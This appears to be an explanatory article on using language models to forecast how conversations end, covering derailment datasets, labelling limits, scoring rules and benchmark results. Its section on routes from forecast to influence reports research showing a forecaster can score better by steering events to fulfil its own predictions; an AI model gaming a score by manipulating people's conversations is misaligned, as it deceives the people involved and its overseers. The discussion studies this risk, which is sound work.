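# Can language models forecast how a conversation will turn out without steering it?

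## What it means to forecast a conversation, and to steer one

Conversational forecasting means predicting how a conversation will turn out while it is still going on. Researchers have tried to predict personal attacks, deals, donations to charity and changes of mind. Increasingly they use language models, the systems behind chatbots, which can read a partial transcript and give a probability for a particular ending. Such forecasts could warn a moderator that an argument is about to turn nasty, or help a therapist see where a session is heading. They could also change the conversation being forecast, so it matters whether a model can forecast a conversation without steering it.

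*Trouble on the Horizon* (Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, 2019) reprints the start of an argument between two Wikipedia editors about which dates a passage should cover. User A asks what the passage refers to, and thinks it should cover June 2010 to December 2011. User B answers that it refers to the Belgian political crisis of 2007 to 2011. A objects that this merges two crises, calls it original research (Wikipedia's term for claims that no published source supports), and asks for a source that dates the crisis back to 2007. B replies sarcastically, and A asks for the source again. B points to four governments in four years, plus two years with none, and tells A that nobody can "sanely claim" these were two separate crises.

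Forecasting this conversation means estimating, after each of the six comments, how likely it is that one editor will personally attack the other. No single comment is outright offensive, but most readers would give a higher probability after the sixth than after the first, because A has asked twice for a source without getting one and the replies have become sharper. The conversation did end in a personal attack.

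Each comment in the argument is an utterance, a word that also covers a chat message or a speaking turn. The personal attack is the outcome, the event that someone wants to predict. A forecaster is a system that reads the conversation so far and gives the probability of the outcome. Kim, Nguyen and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2026), in *Wait! There's a Way Out*, write that probability as

P(derailment | u₁, u₂, …, uₖ)

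where u₁ to uₖ are the utterances so far and the bar means "given". Derailment is a conversation's turn into a personal attack, as moderators or crowdworkers (paid online annotators) have labelled it. Put any other outcome in its place and the general formula is P(outcome | conversation so far).

The forecaster has to recalculate this number after every utterance. *Conversations Gone Awry, But Then?* (Tran, Gangavarapu and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the main difference from ordinary classification, where a model reads a fixed text once and labels it. An attack can come at any moment or not at all, so the forecaster doesn't know how much conversation is left. Other outcomes, such as whether someone found a counselling session helpful, are settled only after the conversation ends.

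*Deal, or no deal (or who knows)?* (Sicilia, Kim and colleagues, 2024) compares two common ways to get a probability from a language model. One is to ask the model whether the outcome will occur and take the probability it assigns to "yes" as its next word. The other is to ask the model to write the probability as a number. The two methods can give different probabilities for the same conversation.

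### Probability, alert and action

The probability, the alert and the action that follows are easy to confuse. The probability is an estimate, such as 60%, of how likely the outcome is. The alert is a yes-or-no decision to warn that the outcome is coming. Usually the designers fix a cutoff, and the system raises an alert the first time the probability goes above it. The action is what someone does about the alert. A moderator might step in, a participant might reword a reply, or everyone might ignore the alert.

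Kim and colleagues argue that existing forecasters merge estimating the risk with deciding whether to raise an alert. A threshold rule raises an alert as soon as a conversation looks tense enough, even if the tension is likely to pass. They had nine volunteers read Reddit arguments one comment at a time and choose when to raise an alert. By the second round, the volunteers were about as accurate as the best model, but they raised false alerts in only 15.6% of the conversations that stayed civil, compared with 36.2% for the model. The experiment was small, with 84 conversations, but the gap is large.

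A correct alert can still lead to a bad action. Kim and colleagues warn that stepping in may break up legitimate disagreement or suppress minority views. A probability that is only logged, without triggering an alert or action, does not change the conversation.

### Scoring the alerts

Tran and colleagues tested 13 models on arguments from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. Half of the conversations ended in a comment that moderators removed for rudeness or hostility. The most accurate model was Gemma2 9B, a fairly small open model from Google. Scaled to 100 conversations, of which 50 derail, its results come to about 38 alerts in the derailing conversations and 17 in the calm ones. The usual measures follow from those two counts:

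- Accuracy is the share of all conversations that the forecaster got right. It caught 38 attacks and correctly stayed silent in 33 calm conversations, so accuracy is 71%.
- Precision is the share of alerts that were right: 38 out of 55, or 69%.
- Recall is the share of derailing conversations in which an alert came before the attack: 38 out of 50, or 76%.
- The false positive rate is the share of calm conversations in which the forecaster raised an alert anyway: 17 out of 50, or 34%.

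A further measure, the horizon, counts how many utterances before the attack the alert came. For Gemma2 the average was 3.9.

These figures depend heavily on the even split. *Conversations Gone Awry* (Zhang, Chang and colleagues, 2018) cites an estimate that roughly 1% of Wikipedia comments are antisocial. If one conversation in 100 derailed, and Gemma2 kept the same recall and false positive rate, then among 10,000 conversations it would catch 76 of the 100 attacks and raise about 3,400 false alerts. Its precision would drop from 69% to about 2%, while a system that never raised an alert would be 99% accurate. A higher threshold would reduce the false alerts but miss more of the attacks, and Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil leave open whether that tradeoff would be acceptable in practice.

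### Scoring the probabilities

All of these measures are based only on alerts. With a threshold of 50%, forecasts of 51% and 99% trigger the same alert, so they count the same. Judging the probabilities themselves requires a different kind of measure and many conversations.

An example from Sicilia and colleagues shows why one conversation isn't enough to judge a forecast. Two Wikipedia editors disagreed about whether a section belonged in an article. OpenAI's GPT-4 put the chance of a personal attack at 25%, and Meta's Llama-2 70B put it at 60%. The conversation ended in conflict, but events with a 25% chance happen one time in four, so GPT-4's estimate may have been reasonable.

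A forecaster is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often the outcomes happen, so that outcomes given a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. Calibration is useful but easy to achieve. If half of all conversations derail, a forecaster that gives 50% every time is perfectly calibrated but can't tell which conversations are more likely to derail. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, therefore describe the goal of forecasting as sharpness subject to calibration. Forecasts are sharper the closer they are to 0% or 100%.

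The Brier score rewards both qualities at once. It is the mean squared difference between the forecast p and the result y, where y is 1 if the outcome happened and 0 if it didn't:

Brier score = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Lower is better. A forecast of 50% is always off by 0.5, whichever way the conversation ends, so a forecaster that always gives 50% gets exactly 0.25. The Brier skill score turns this into a comparison with a reference forecaster:

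Skill score = 1 − (Brier score / reference Brier score)

The reference is usually a forecaster that always gives the average rate of the outcome. On a dataset where half of the conversations derail, that rate is 50% and the reference score is 0.25, so a model that always gives 50% has a skill score of zero.

In a made-up example, three forecasters read ten conversations, five of which derail. Each forecaster raises an alert when its estimated probability of derailment goes above 50%.

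| Forecaster | Forecasts | Calibrated? | Accuracy | Brier score | Skill score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 50% for all ten | Yes | 50% | 0.25 | 0% |
| Moderate | 80% for five (four derail), 20% for five (one derails) | Yes | 80% | 0.16 | 36% |
| Overconfident | 100% and 0% for the same two groups | No | 80% | 0.20 | 20% |

The moderate and overconfident forecasters raise identical alerts, and only the Brier score distinguishes them. The overconfident forecaster has a better Brier score than the constant one, even though it is worse calibrated. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (Hoessly, 2025) lists the belief that a low Brier score proves good calibration as a common mistake.

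Hoessly also warns against comparing Brier scores across datasets. If only 10% of conversations derail, a forecaster that always predicts 10% gets a Brier score of 0.09, which looks impressive even though the forecaster doesn't distinguish between conversations. The skill score corrects for this, but a low skill score can mean either that the forecaster is poor or that the conversations were hard for anyone to predict. For example, if every conversation were a coin flip, a forecaster that knew the exact odds would still get a Brier score of about 0.25 and show no skill.

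The score comes from meteorology. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, was worried that weather forecasters would play the system and report whatever scored well rather than what they expected. He wanted a scheme that would "influence the forecaster in no undesirable way". (His original version adds the errors for rain and for no rain, so its values are twice the modern ones.)

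Statisticians call a scoring rule strictly proper if reporting one's true belief gives a better expected score than any other report. This guarantee assumes that the report does not affect the outcome.

For the Brier score, a little algebra shows where that assumption comes in. If the true probability of the outcome is q and the forecaster reports p, the expected score is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first term is the forecaster's error, which is zero when p equals q. The second is the uncertainty of the conversation. If the forecast doesn't affect q, the forecaster can't change the second term, so its best strategy is to forecast honestly. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, note that most work on scoring rules assumes the forecast has no such effect, and that a 1956 paper by McCarthy states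 this assumption explicitly. The assumption is safe for rain, but two people in an argument can read a forecast about themselves and react to it.

### Three routes from forecast to influence

Steering means making an outcome more or less likely, through the forecast itself or through what someone says because of it. It doesn't require any intention, and it isn't always bad. A moderator who wants early warning of a fight presumably hopes to prevent the fight. A forecast can end up steering a conversation by three routes:

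1. **People see it.** Chang, Schluger and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2022), in *Thread With Caution*, built a browser extension called ConvoWizard that warned ChangeMyView users when their conversation was at risk of derailing. In a randomised experiment, users who got the warning spent 9% longer on their replies than users who didn't. They also tended to edit their drafts towards lower risk, as the forecaster itself estimated it, while users without a warning tended to edit towards higher risk. The effects were small, but the forecast had become part of the conversation.

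2. **A system chooses its words by it.** A chatbot can draft several replies, estimate how the other person would react to each, and send the one with the most promising estimate. The debating system in *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (2026) does something close to this: one component generates candidate sentences, and another picks those it rates most persuasive. The choice need not happen during the conversation, because developers can also train a model in advance to produce replies that persuade. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, found that additional training of this general kind made models up to 51% more persuasive on political issues. Where such methods raised persuasiveness, they also lowered factual accuracy.

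3. **Training rewards forecasts that come true.** If a forecaster's report can move q, then honesty is no longer the only way to a good score. Pushing q towards 0 or 1 shrinks the term q(1 − q), because an outcome that is nearly certain is easy to predict. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, showed in a mathematical model that strictly proper scoring rules can reward a forecaster for manipulating events in this way. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, reached a related result: when a prediction is performative, meaning that it changes the probability of what it predicts, the report with the best expected score is generally not an accurate one. Both results concern what the scoring rule rewards. Whether a real language model would learn to exploit it is a separate question.

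A forecaster that runs on finished transcripts can't steer the conversation by any of these routes, because no participant sees its forecast, no system speaks because of it, and the outcome was settled before it read the first line. Gemma2's 71% accuracy comes from this kind of test, in which the model reads an old Reddit argument with the last comment hidden. Sicilia and colleagues also train some of their models this way, rewarding them for accurate forecasts on logged dialogues, where a model can raise its score only by forecasting better.

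## The conversation datasets and how their outcomes are labelled

Old conversations are easy to find, but reliable labels for how they ended are harder to get. Depending on the dataset, a crowdworker, a moderator or one of the participants decides whether each conversation ended in an attack, a deal or a change of mind, and any of them can miss things.

Many of the datasets come with ConvoKit, an open-source Python toolkit developed mainly at Cornell University. Chang, Chiam and colleagues (2020), in *ConvoKit*, describe it as a unified framework for representing and manipulating conversations. A researcher can download a dataset with one command and run the same code on Wikipedia arguments and camping negotiations. The toolkit also includes a ready-made forecasting model, and Tran and colleagues released their 13-model benchmark as part of it. This convenience is probably one reason so much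 forecasting research uses the same few datasets.

### Personal attacks on Wikipedia

Zhang and colleagues built the first version of Conversations Gone Awry from talk pages, where Wikipedia editors discuss changes to articles. They reconstructed about 50 million conversations from the edit history of these pages. That was too many to read, so they first used a classifier to score each comment for toxicity. A conversation became a candidate for the derailed group if one comment scored at least 0.6 and every earlier comment scored below 0.4, and for the civil group if all of its comments scored below 0.4.

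Three crowdworkers then read each apparently derailed conversation and judged whether the last comment was "rude, insulting, or disrespectful" towards another participant. The researchers kept only the 14% of candidates on which all three agreed that it was. A second group looked for rudeness earlier in those conversations and found it in 5% of them, which the researchers dropped.

Zhang and colleagues paired each derailed conversation with a civil one from the same talk page, as close in time as possible. Some topics, such as politics and religion, attract more hostility, so without the pairing a forecaster could do well by recognising those topics and learn nothing about how people talk to each other.

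This left 1,270 conversations, averaging 4.6 comments each. Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil later repeated the procedure on longer conversations, with at least four comments before the attack, and brought the total to 4,188. The larger version has about 30,000 comments, or seven per conversation.

### Removed comments on ChangeMyView

The Reddit version of Conversations Gone Awry takes its labels from moderators instead of crowdworkers. Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil counted a conversation as derailed if moderators removed a comment under the forum's Rule 2, "Don't be rude or hostile to other users", and the commenter had already taken part in the conversation. They paired each derailed conversation with one that had no removed comment and was under the same original post.

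Their version had 6,842 conversations. Tran and colleagues roughly tripled its size by extending the collection period to 2022. They also excluded any conversation containing a comment that had disappeared for some other reason, because the remaining text no longer matched what the participants had seen.

Published figures for the size of this enlarged set differ. Tran and colleagues, who built it, report 19,578 conversations, while Kim and colleagues credit them with 20,576 and don't explain the extra 998. The smaller figure is almost certainly right for the released dataset. ConvoKit's documentation lists 19,578 conversations with 116,793 comments, or about six each. Yuan, De Kock and Leckie (2026), in *Leveraging Speech Acts for Low-Data and Cross-Domain Conversation Derailment Forecasting*, also use 19,578. The standard split puts 60% of the data into training, and their training set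 of 11,802 conversations is 60% of 19,578 but 57% of 20,576.

Yuan and colleagues also use a smaller dataset of 202 derailed and 696 civil conversations from GitHub, a site where programmers work on software together. Most of the derailed conversations come from threads that moderators locked as "too heated", "spam" or "off-topic". OpenAI's GPT-4o and human checkers then identified the toxic comments.

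### Changed minds and donations

ChangeMyView also has a built-in label for persuasion. When a reply changes the view of the person who started the discussion, that person answers with a delta (the symbol Δ) and explains how and why. Tan, Niculae and colleagues (2016), in *Winning Arguments*, collected 20,626 discussions from January 2013 to August 2015, with about 1.26 million posts and comments. Other readers can award deltas too, but the researchers counted only those from the original poster.

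To study what makes an argument persuasive, Tan and colleagues built matched pairs of their own. For each argument that won a delta, they found a losing argument under the same post whose opening reply used the most similar words. They measured this with the Jaccard similarity

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

where A and B are the sets of words in the two replies, leaving out very common words such as "the". If two replies have 30 words in common and use 120 different words between them, their similarity is 0.25. The researchers ended up with 4,263 pairs in which two people tried to persuade the same poster, often with similar points. They used only discussions with at least ten challengers, and at least three failed attempts before the poster's last reply, so that the poster had probably seen enough of the losing arguments.

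*Persuasion for Good* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2019) introduced the PersuasionForGood dataset. The researchers recruited people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, and randomly assigned one person in each pair to persuade the other to give part of their pay to the charity Save the Children. The persuaders received tips on tactics, while their partners knew only that the conversation would be about a charity. Each person had to take at least ten turns. Afterwards, both privately entered how much they wanted to donate.

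The dataset has 1,017 conversations, and 54% of the people being persuaded gave something. A donation is a more reliable label than a delta, because the money came out of their pay and they entered the amount in private. But the average donation was only 35 cents, so it's hard to know how well the results apply to larger decisions.

### Deals and group decisions

Negotiation datasets also rely on role play. In CaSiNo, two people pretend to be neighbours at a campsite and divide packages of food, water and firewood according to their own preferences. ConvoKit's copy has 1,030 negotiations. In CraigslistBargain, a buyer and a seller haggle over an item from the classified-ads site Craigslist. In Deal or No Deal, two people divide a set of objects that they value differently.

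In all three, the outcome is whether the two sides agree and on what terms. The participants determine the label themselves, so nobody has to interpret the outcome afterwards. The weakness is that participants lose very little by walking away from imaginary goods such as firewood. *Seamlessly Integrating Factual Information and Social Content with Persuasive Dialogue* (2022) mentions CraigslistBargain and Deal or No Deal as data for building systems that negotiate, so the same transcripts can train a model to forecast a negotiation or to take part in one.

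For group decisions, ConvoKit has almost 400,000 debates from 2005 to 2018 about whether to delete a Wikipedia article. Around 150,000 editors made about 3.2 million contributions, or about eight per debate. The outcome is the decision on the article. ConvoKit also has transcripts of oral arguments at the US Supreme Court, where lawyers answer the justices' questions and the outcome is the later ruling. The justices also read written briefs and discuss the case in private, so a forecaster with only the transcript is missing much of what decides the case.

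### What the labels miss

How often an outcome occurs in a dataset can depend on the world or on how researchers put the dataset together.

| Dataset | Conversations | Outcome | Who supplies the label | Share with the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations Gone Awry, Wikipedia | 4,188 | Personal attack | Crowdworkers | 50%, by design |
| Conversations Gone Awry, ChangeMyView (enlarged) | 19,578 | Comment removed under Rule 2 | Moderators | 50%, by design |
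| GitHub | 898 | Toxic comment | Moderators, GPT-4o and human checkers | 22%, by design |
| Winning Arguments | 20,626 | Delta | Original poster | About 30% of busy discussions |
| PersuasionForGood | 1,017 | Donation | Person being persuaded | 54% |

The 50% attack rate comes from the matched pairs, so a forecaster trained on them needs its probabilities lowered before anyone uses it on an ordinary talk page. The GitHub set's builders also chose its ratio, aiming for four civil threads for every toxic one.

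Pairing also makes the task harder by deliberately removing topic as a clue. A real moderator would use the knowledge that an argument about religion is riskier than one about train timetables. Accuracy on these datasets therefore measures how well a forecaster reads the exchange itself, which isn't quite the same as how well it would do on a live forum.

**Recoveries are mostly missing from the Wikipedia data.** If an editor writes something rude, apologises, and the discussion continues peacefully, the rude comment keeps the conversation out of the civil group, and the lack of a later attack keeps it out of the derailed group. Similarly, a conversation whose most toxic comment scored 0.5 was too toxic for the civil group but not toxic enough for the derailed group. Kim and colleagues call the Wikipedia set less naturalistic for this reason and focus on ChangeMyView, where earlier comments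 can be rude. This matters for false alerts because a forecaster can't learn to recognise recoveries from data that lacks them.

Zhang and colleagues looked at Wikipedia conversations that both their models and their human volunteers had misjudged. Some had seemed likely to end in an attack but stayed civil because someone kept a level head or made amends. A conversation can also recover after an attack, but Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil give each conversation only one label, so two editors who insult each other and then make up get the same label as two who insult each other and never speak again. They describe the single label as a major limitation.

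**Subtle attacks are missing too.** Zhang and colleagues chose to include only attacks they could be sure of, which meant missing others. An insult had to be obvious enough for the classifier to flag it and for three crowdworkers to agree on it. It also had to come from one of the first two people to speak, so the data leave out attacks by people who joined later. A forecaster that scores well on this dataset may still be poor at anticipating subtle attacks.

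**On ChangeMyView, the label depends on the moderators.** If they miss or tolerate a rude comment, the conversation can be labelled civil, and a forecaster that correctly expected the rudeness then gets a false positive. Tran and colleagues see an advantage in these labels because they come from decisions moderators made while running the forum, the same decisions an early-warning system would support. But a forecaster trained on them learns what one group of moderators removes, and Kim and colleagues warn that other communities may define derailment differently.

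The enlarged set excludes any conversation with a deleted comment, so it too may miss some recoveries, such as when a user regrets a harsh comment and deletes it.

**A delta shows only what the poster admits.** A poster might change their mind a week later, or change it during the discussion and prefer not to say so. Another might award a delta to be polite. Nobody measured posters' opinions before and after, so we can't count these cases. The posters are also unusual, because the forum requires them to explain their view at some length, reply to challengers and be open to changing their minds. A forecaster trained on their discussions could easily overestimate how often people elsewhere will admit to being wrong.

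### Why logs can't show what would have happened

Zhang and colleagues found that Wikipedia conversations that opened with a direct question were more likely to end in an attack, while those that opened with a greeting or hedged language, such as "I don't think", were more likely to stay civil. The data don't establish that editors could prevent attacks by wording their first comment more softly, because each conversation happened only once, with the words people chose.

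A made-up example shows how misleading the pattern could be. Suppose an irritated editor and a calm editor each start 50 conversations. The irritated editor opens bluntly 80% of the time, and the calm editor 20% of the time. Whether or not the opening was blunt, 60% of the irritated editor's conversations end in an attack, compared with 20% of the calm editor's.

There are then 50 blunt openings, 40 from the irritated editor and 10 from the calm one, and 26 of them lead to an attack. Of the 50 polite openings, 14 do:

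P(attack | blunt opening) = 26/50 = 52%

P(attack | polite opening) = 14/50 = 28%

A forecaster would be right to treat a blunt opening as a warning sign. But if both editors had to open politely every time, there would still be 40 attacks in 100 conversations, exactly as before. Statisticians write this second kind of probability as

P(attack | do(polite opening)) = 40%

where "do" means that someone imposed the polite opening, instead of merely observing it. The bluntness was a sign of the irritation, and the irritation led to the attacks. In real conversations bluntness probably does some harm of its own, but the logs alone can't separate the two effects.

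Matching controls only for the factors that researchers match on. Two Wikipedia conversations from the same talk page have a similar topic, but an editor in one of them may have been having a much worse day.

*Winning Arguments* has a real example of the same difficulty. Tan and colleagues found that the first two people to challenge a post were three times as likely to win a delta as the tenth. They suspected that experienced debaters might arrive first, so they repeated the analysis with people who were new to the forum, and the early advantage remained. Experience is therefore an unlikely explanation, but people may also reply faster when they spot an easy mistake, in which case replying sooner wouldn't itself improve a challenger's chances.

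Tan and colleagues also found 129 cases in which a challenger replied six or more times in a back-and-forth with the poster, and none of these challengers won a delta. Stopping after the third reply wouldn't necessarily have helped them. Posters who are persuaded have less reason to keep arguing, so the longest exchanges are mostly those where persuasion has already failed. Tan and colleagues say they don't claim causal explanations for any of their findings.

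PersuasionForGood has this problem too, even though it assigned the persuader role at random. Random assignment kept skilled persuaders from picking easy targets, but persuaders still chose their words as the conversation went along. A persuader might mention how to donate because the other person already sounded willing, which would make that tactic look more effective in the data than it was.

A sign of irritation is useful to a model that only predicts how a conversation will turn out, whether or not it causes anything, but causation matters a great deal when a system uses forecasts to choose its words. Zhang and colleagues suggest finding the causes of derailment through randomised experiments, in which chance decides what people say or see.

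### Consent and privacy

Such experiments interfere with people's conversations, which makes consent more important. In April 2025, ChangeMyView's moderators disclosed that researchers from the University of Zurich had posted AI-generated comments on the forum to test how persuasive the comments were. The researchers had not told users or obtained the moderators' approval.

Collecting old conversations is less intrusive, but the people in them weren't writing for a dataset. Kim and colleagues point out that their Reddit and Wikipedia data are publicly accessible, and they paraphrase comments and anonymise speakers in their examples. They took more care with the nine volunteers in their own experiment. An ethics board reviewed the study, and the volunteers knew that their answers would become public data and never saw the attacks.

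*WikiConv* (Hua, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues, 2018), the collection behind the Wikipedia dataset, records edits and deletions as well as the comments themselves, so it can include things people have tried to take back. Other datasets add information about the speakers. *Webis ChangeMyView Corpus 2020 (Webis-CMV-20)* (2020) combines discussions with the authors' earlier posts and with personal characteristics derived from those posts. In PersuasionForGood, participants filled in questionnaires about their personality, moral values, age and income. These details might help a forecaster estimate who will donate. They could also help a persuader choose a tactic for each person, and Wang and colleagues collected them with such personalised persuasion in mind.

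## Predicting personal attacks while a discussion unfolds

A derailment forecaster has to give a new probability of a personal attack after every comment, but each conversation in Conversations Gone Awry provides only one yes-or-no label to learn from. The label doesn't show how likely an attack was after the second comment or the fifth, and nobody could verify such a probability.

### From transcript to alert

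Suppose the attack in the argument about the Belgian political crisis came right after the six comments. In training, the model would read all six at once, with "yes" as the correct answer. For a calm conversation, it would read everything except the last comment, with "no" as the correct answer. In testing, it would make a forecast after each of the six comments, without seeing the attack.

For models that generate text, Tran and colleagues wrote a prompt that asks whether the conversation will derail "now or at any point in the future". The answer has to start with "Yes" or "No". Before a language model writes a word, it gives every possible next word a score. The researchers keep only the scores for "Yes" and "No" and convert them into a probability:

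P(derailment) = e^(yes score) / (e^(yes score) + e^(no score))

If "Yes" scores 2 and "No" scores 1, the probability is 73%.

The researchers pick the alert threshold that gives the highest accuracy on the validation set, a fifth of the conversations, kept out of training. They then measure performance on another fifth, the test set. The first forecast to cross the threshold triggers the alert, so one high forecast after the second comment is enough to count the conversation as a predicted derailment, even if every later forecast is close to zero.

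Tuning the threshold makes a surprisingly large difference. Without it, Gemma2's accuracy fell from 71.0% to 67.4%. Tran and colleagues trained each of their six best models five times, and 28 of the 30 tuned thresholds were above 50%, with an average of 65%.

This is probably partly because every extra comment is another chance to raise a false alert. If, in a made-up example, a calm conversation had an independent 10% chance of triggering a false alert after each of five comments, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. The effect is smaller in practice because real forecasts for neighbouring comments tend to be similar, but a forecaster that gets many chances still needs a stricter threshold than one that gets only one.

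### Why the training favours present tension

Kementchedjhieva and Søgaard (2021) pointed out in *Dynamic Forecasting of Conversation Derailment* that the model is trained to judge only whether the next comment will be an attack, but is tested on whether any later comment will be.

As Tran and colleagues explain, the model therefore doesn't learn that heated moments can pass. Suppose two people get into a heated exchange, apologise, and finish on good terms. In training, the model makes its only forecast for this conversation near the end, when the apologies are already in the transcript. In testing, it also has to make a forecast at the worst moment, and the probability it gives for an attack is likely to be too high.

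Some evidence suggests that forecasting models rely heavily on the most recent comment. When Tran and colleagues gave Gemma2 only the newest comment at each step, its accuracy fell by just 2.3 percentage points, to 68.7%. DeBERTaV3-large, a smaller model, lost only one point.

Kim and colleagues found that after Gemma2 raised an alert, its estimated probability of a personal attack fell at the next comment 61% of the time in the 84 conversations they also showed to volunteers, and 55% of the time in the full test set. These drops are weaker evidence, because an alert means the estimate was unusually high, and a noisy estimate is likely to fall after an unusually high value.

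### From CRAFT to fine-tuned language models

The first derailment forecasters made their predictions from the opening comment and the first reply. CRAFT, which Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil introduced in 2019, updates its forecast as the conversation goes on. It is a recurrent neural network, which reads text in order and keeps a running numerical summary. One part summarises each comment word by word, and another combines those summaries into a summary of the conversation so far.

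A few thousand labelled conversations weren't enough to train CRAFT, which did no better than guessing when trained on them alone. The researchers first trained it to generate the next comment in a million unlabelled Wikipedia conversations before training it to predict attacks. The order of the comments improved accuracy by only a few percentage points. When the researchers shuffled the comments throughout training and testing, accuracy fell from 66.5% to 65% on Wikipedia and from 63.4% to 59.5% on ChangeMyView.

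In 2021, Kementchedjhieva and Søgaard replaced CRAFT's network with BERT, a model that Google had already trained on large amounts of general text. They compared the two on F1, a combined score for precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

BERT beat CRAFT by 2.1 points on Wikipedia and 1.2 on ChangeMyView. In the same study, CRAFT's average accuracy over ten training runs was two to three points below the published figures, although the best run came close to them. Chance differences between training runs can apparently affect accuracy about as much as a new architecture does.

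They then tried to fix the mismatch between training and testing by also training on unfinished conversations, which they called dynamic training. Each conversation became up to three examples, ending one, two or three comments before the outcome, and the shorter versions counted for a third as much as the full one. This worked fairly well on Wikipedia, where the share of correct warnings that came only at the last possible moment fell from 17.5% to 7.5% and F1 dropped by half a point. On ChangeMyView, F1 dropped from 68.5% to 61.7%, below the 67% that a system would have scored by raising an alert in every conversation.

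Kementchedjhieva and Søgaard blamed noise in the ChangeMyView data. An automatic classifier found toxic language before the last comment in 31.9% of those conversations, compared with 0.1% on Wikipedia. But some of this noise must come from people who were rude and then calmed down, which is what a forecaster most needs to learn about. A rude exchange halfway through a conversation is labeled "yes" or "no" depending on what happens later, and a small dataset makes it hard for the model to learn to tell the two kinds apart.

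Tran and colleagues went back to training on the last moment. For their 2025 benchmark, they trained each of the 13 models five times. The newest were generative language models that the researchers had fine-tuned, meaning trained further on labelled conversations. These six models show the range:

| Model | Accuracy | Recall | False positive rate | Mean horizon | Forecast recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
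| CRAFT | 62.8% | 81.1% | 55.5% | 4.7 | +4.9 |
| BERT-base | 65.3% | 70.1% | 39.5% | 4.4 | +1.9 |
| RoBERTa-large | 68.6% | 73.4% | 36.1% | 4.2 | +1.6 |
| Phi4 14B | 70.5% | 78.4% | 37.5% | 4.1 | +2.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 70.7% | 76.0% | 34.6% | 4.0 | +2.9 |
| Gemma2 9B | 71.0% | 76.1% | 34.2% | 3.9 | +1.8 |

The improvement since CRAFT comes entirely from fewer false alerts. CRAFT catches more attacks than Gemma2, but it raises an alert in more than half of the calm conversations. Most of the gain didn't require a very large model. RoBERTa-large, an improved relative of BERT with about 355 million parameters (the numbers a model adjusts in training), scores 5.8 points higher than CRAFT. Gemma2, which has about 25 times as many parameters as RoBERTa-large, scores 8.2 points higher than CRAFT.

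### Mean horizon and forecast recovery

Mean horizon is the average number of comments between the alert and the attack, for attacks that the forecaster caught. The time this gives a moderator depends on how fast people reply. In the original tests of CRAFT, more than half of the correct warnings came at least three hours before the attack in Wikipedia conversations and at least two hours before it on ChangeMyView.

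A long horizon doesn't necessarily mean a forecaster is good. A system that raised an alert after the first comment of every conversation would have the longest horizon possible. CRAFT's horizon is almost a full comment longer than Gemma2's, but CRAFT also raises many more false alerts.

Forecast recovery, which Tran and colleagues introduced, measures what happens after the alert. A recovery is a conversation in which the forecaster raised an alert, but its last forecast was back below the threshold. The recovery is correct if the conversation stayed calm and incorrect if it derailed:

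Recovery = (correct recoveries − incorrect recoveries) / all test conversations

For Gemma2, correct recoveries make up 8.4% of all test conversations and incorrect ones 6.6%, a difference of +1.8 percentage points. By the end of the conversations, Gemma2 had in effect withdrawn about half of its false alerts and about one in six of its correct ones.

Tran and colleagues also show that recovery equals a model's accuracy if only the last forecast counted, minus its accuracy under the usual rule, where the first alert is final. If only the last forecast counted, Gemma2 would score 72.8% and CRAFT 67.7%, a gap of 5.1 points instead of 8.2. CRAFT has the best recovery score of all 13 models mainly because it has so many false alerts to withdraw, though it withdraws a slightly smaller share of them than Gemma2 does.

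Recovery scores also show a benefit of context that is mostly not visible in accuracy. When Gemma2 could read only the newest comment, its recovery score fell from +1.8 to −4.7 because it withdrew many more correct alerts. A tool that keeps showing people an updated risk needs to withdraw false alerts and keep correct ones. Tran and colleagues suggest that Mistral 7B might suit such a tool better than Gemma2, since its accuracy is almost the same and its recovery score is higher.

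### How often an alert is right

Gemma2's precision of 69% depends on the benchmark's even split. On a forum where one conversation in twenty derails, only about 10% of its alerts would be right. The easiest way to see why is to use odds:

odds after an alert = odds before × (recall / false positive rate)

Gemma2 has a recall of 76.1% and a false positive rate of 34.2%, so an alert multiplies the odds of an attack by about 2.2 (76.1 / 34.2), whatever the odds were before.

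| Conversations that derail | Odds before | Odds after an alert | Alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 to 1 | 2.2 to 1 | 69% |
| 1 in 20 | 1 to 19 | 2.2 to 19 | 10% |
| 1 in 100 | 1 to 99 | 2.2 to 99 | 2% |

If 50 of 1,000 conversations derailed, Gemma2 would raise 38 correct alerts and about 325 false ones. For half of its alerts to be correct at the same recall, its false positive rate would have to fall from 34% to 4%.

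Such a forecaster would be a poor basis for automatic warnings, but it could still help a moderator decide what to read. The 363 conversations with alerts contain about three-quarters of the attacks, and only about 2% of the other 637 derail.

The calculation assumes that recall and the false positive rate stay the same outside the benchmark. They might not, because many ordinary conversations are probably easier to recognise as calm than the benchmark's matched ones.

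### Asking general-purpose models

Fine-tuning requires thousands of labelled conversations, so some researchers have instead prompted general-purpose models. In *Can LLMs Be Efficient Predictors of Conversational Derailment?*, Olpadkar, Bajaj and Barrett (2025) asked several models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for a true-or-false forecast after each comment. Some of their prompts included up to 200 examples.

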